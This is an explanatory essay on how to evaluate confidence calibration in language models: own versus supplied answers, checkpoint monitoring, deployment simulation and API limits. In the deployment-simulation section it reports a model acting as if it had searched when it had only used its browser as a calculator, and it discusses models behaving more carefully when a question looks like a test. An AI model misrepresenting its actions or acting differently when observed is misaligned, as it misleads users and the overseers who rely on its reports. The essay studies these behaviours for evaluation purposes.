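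A model that checks students' answers needs a test on students' answers, ideally a few hundred real ones that a teacher has marked. A model that checks another model's output needs a test on that model's output. Kim and Kang advise calibrating such a checker on answers from the source it will check. The share of right answers in the test should also match the share the checker will see in use. Suppose a checker gives high confidence to 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On a four-option benchmark, where one answer in four is right, 47% of its high-confidence answers are right. In a class that gets 80% of its answers right, the figure is 91%. If the students change, or a new version replaces the model under review, the developer should test the checker again.

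A paper that compares confidence measures should test them on both supplied answers and the model's own, and report the results separately. Pooling the answers can make a useless measure look good. Suppose a measure gives 0.9 to all 100 of a model's own answers, 80 of them right, and 0.3 to 100 supplied answers, 25 of them right. It can't separate right from wrong within either set, so its AUROC is 0.5 on each. On the pooled answers, its AUROC is 0.78, because it scores the model's own answers higher and those are more often right.

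Developers who monitor a model during training can score supplied answers at every checkpoint and generate answers at some of them. They should also generate answers whenever the training method changes. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, raised the average AUROC of its confidence from 0.806 to 0.879 and lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. DPO and GRPO, which train a model towards preferred or rewarded answers, made its confidence less reliable. They suggest that imitation pushes probabilities towards the frequencies in the training data, while rewards push them towards whichever answer scores better, even if the difference is slight. Their training data included the question of whether an answer is correct, so ordinary fine-tuning may help less. But the result is a good reason not to assume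 that a threshold from an earlier stage of training still works.

| Use | Answers to test on | Prompt for the test | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that declines when unsure | Its own | The deployed prompt | Setting the threshold on benchmark options |
| Model that checks people's or other models' answers | Supplied answers from the source it will check | The checking prompt, with the answer in the same turn as in use | Using distractors in place of real mistakes |
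| Paper comparing confidence measures | Both, with separate results | The same prompt for both sources | Pooling the two sets |
| Monitoring during training | Supplied, with periodic checks by generation | One fixed prompt for all checkpoints | Skipping the check when the training method changes |

### Designs between the two

An evaluator can turn the model's own samples into multiple-choice options. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, using Google's PaLM 2 Large and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They sampled four answers to each question at temperature 1, removed duplicates, labeled the rest with letters and had the model choose one.

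The order of the options in this format affects the model's choice, so Ren and colleagues shuffled them and averaged the results. If two options are right, the model may split its probability between them and give each 0.45, which looks less confident than giving 0.9 to a single right option. If all the samples are wrong, the model still has to choose one, so they added "None of the above" as an option. They also tried asking the model separately whether the chosen answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC of four scores for the chosen answer.

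| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log probability of the chosen letter | 0.53 |
| Probability of "None of the above", reversed | 0.73 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if the chosen answer is correct | 0.74 |
| Probability of "Yes" minus probability of "None of the above" | 0.75 |

The model's choices were the same or nearly the same in all four rows, so the differences come from the scores. Being the best of the listed options is evidently weak evidence that an answer is right. The labels came from a model that graded truthfulness with 90–95% accuracy, so small gaps such as 0.74 against 0.75 mean little.

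Ren and colleagues designed this to measure confidence, but it also works as a test design. Every wrong option is an error the model makes, and once someone has graded the options, the evaluator can test any number of confidence measures on them. It doesn't save any grading, though, and removing duplicates discards information about how often the model gives each answer. If three of the four samples are the same wrong answer, users will see that error far more often than its single place on the list suggests, so an evaluator estimating the error rate users face should count that option three times.

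Wrong answers from other models can serve as distractors. They are real mistakes, and the evaluator can grade them once and reuse them to test many models. But on some questions no other model will have made a mistake, and dropping those questions makes the test harder than the original benchmark. Using other models' answers also leaves out any mistakes that only the tested model makes.

The evaluator can also keep the benchmark's options and measure how many of the model's own answers they include. This requires sampling the model's free answers and having a grader match each one to an option where possible. The overlap among wrong answers matters most. In the 100-question example, the options could cover all 60 of the model's right answers but only 16 of its 40 wrong ones. That 40% overlap has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that many of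 the model's errors are missing from the test.

### Differences between a laboratory and real use

A test on a model's own answers can still misrepresent how the model behaves in use. A company might add a system prompt (standing instructions) that asks for one-sentence replies, which changes both the answers and their token scores. Search tools can correct some errors and introduce others. The model may also answer a question differently after a user has argued with it for ten turns than at the start of a conversation. Users also ask different questions from those in benchmarks, and ask some much more often than others.

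Developers can reproduce many of these conditions by regenerating replies in real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used a grading model to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as fabricating facts, and compared the rates with those in real use after release.

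Forecasts from the regenerated replies were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For categories whose rate changed by at least half, they had the right direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for forecasts from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test prompts. Assuming no change was harder to outperform. For GPT-5.4, the regenerated replies gave a better forecast than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories overall, and in 8 of the 11 whose rate had changed by at least half.

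The researchers separated two possible causes of the errors, how the laboratory ran the model and the mix of conversations. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations and compared the results with the real rates. To measure the second, they compared its replies in GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies in its own. The way the laboratory ran the model caused the largest errors. The worst forecast was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. If the laboratory had reproduced real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

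Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour, but a developer could run the same check on confidence scores by regenerating replies in conversations that the current model has already had, then comparing the confidence scores with those from real use. If they differ, the developer should correct the laboratory set-up before collecting a more representative set of questions.

Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because an unreleased model shouldn't act on live systems. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent. At first, a model that compared real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services, the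 error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

Real conversations also look less like tests. In a separate call, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of regenerated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples in every conventional test set. If a model states its confidence more carefully when a question looks like an exam, a conventional benchmark will overstate how careful the model is with users.

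Outside researchers rarely have access to such conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, against 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. Predictions were much worse for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks. WildChat is also limited by the kinds of conversations it contains. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about two-thirds of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

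The main drawback of using real conversations for a confidence test is that their questions come without reference answers. A grader can often recognise misbehaviour from the conversation alone, but has to know the correct answer to label a response right or wrong. One solution is to draw a random sample of factual questions from real use and pay people to research the answers. The sample has to be random if the threshold is for ordinary users. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent average use. Confidence figures from such prompts wouldn't represent it either.

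### What closed models allow

Many published tests need the probabilities of tokens that the evaluator chooses, so they can only be run on models that provide those probabilities. Ren and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023, when OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from GPT-3. The letter for "None of the above" was often not among them, and the API returned no probabilities at all for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

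Access to token probabilities is still restricted. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models in the GPT-5 series don't support them. In another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off, but not when the reply has to follow a fixed data format. These are users' reports, but *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page, notes that the available settings differ between models. An evaluator should send a trial request to the exact model before planning a test that relies on token probabilities. If they are available only with reasoning off, the results may not apply to a product that has it on.

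To compute the token score of a supplied answer, the evaluator also has to put that answer in the model's reply. Anthropic's *Create a Message* documents a way to do this, called prefill, but newer models don't support it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, prefilling returns an error on both models. Even if such a model returned the probabilities of the tokens it writes, the evaluator would get the token score of "sand" only if the model happened to write "sand".

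The guide also tells developers to leave out the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and reasoning is always on. LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to different providers' models, likewise tells users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to leave the temperature unset. Evaluators therefore can't use greedy decoding to get one fixed answer per question on these models. This does little harm to a test of the deployed chatbot, because developers who build on the models have to accept the same defaults. It matters more in a paper that compares models, since the defaults may differ between them.

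An evaluator can still ask the model to state its confidence in both kinds of answer. The OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces accept earlier assistant turns written by the developer, so the evaluator can paste in a supplied answer as the model's previous reply and then ask how likely it is to be correct. Anthropic tells developers to send the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so the model's own answer may come with its reasoning, while a pasted answer has none. To compare the two fairly, the evaluator should leave the reasoning out for both, and add a separate test with it included if the deployed system keeps it.

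An evaluator can also approximate P(True) by asking for a verdict many times and counting how often the model answers "True". With 50 verdicts per answer, the standard error is up to 7 percentage points, and the test needs 50 times as many model calls. With reasoning on, this method measures the verdict the model reaches after thinking, not the probability that Kadavath and colleagues read directly. Consistency measures need only repeated samples, so they work on closed models too.

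### What a report should state

Kim and Kang end their paper with a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token scores, and their results suggest which items matter most. Changing the text before the answer moved the difference in ECE between the two measures by 0.287 on average. With the token score read after the bare question, a stricter grading rule moved it by 0.181, a different way of combining token probabilities by 0.054, and a different formula for calibration error by at most 0.027. Adapted to the choice between own and supplied answers, a report should state:

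- whether the claim is about a confidence measure or about a particular model in use;
- where the scored answers came from and, for supplied answers, who wrote them and their exact wording;
- the model version, prompt, sampling settings, tools and reasoning setting that produced the model's own answers;
- the full text before each answer when the model scored it, including whether the answer was in the user's turn or the assistant's;
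- how the evaluator calculated the confidence score;
- who or what graded the answers, with what instruction, and how often the grader agreed with a person on a sample;
- how many answers were right and wrong, and how many the evaluator dropped (in one of Kim and Kang's 20 combinations, about 10% of replies were unusable, often because a long answer reached the length limit before the model gave its confidence);
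- AUROC and ECE for each source separately, with confidence intervals (the measure with the better AUROC changed with the context in 13 of the 20 combinations, but the intervals supported only 8 of these reversals);
- for supplied answers, what share of the model's own wrong answers they cover.
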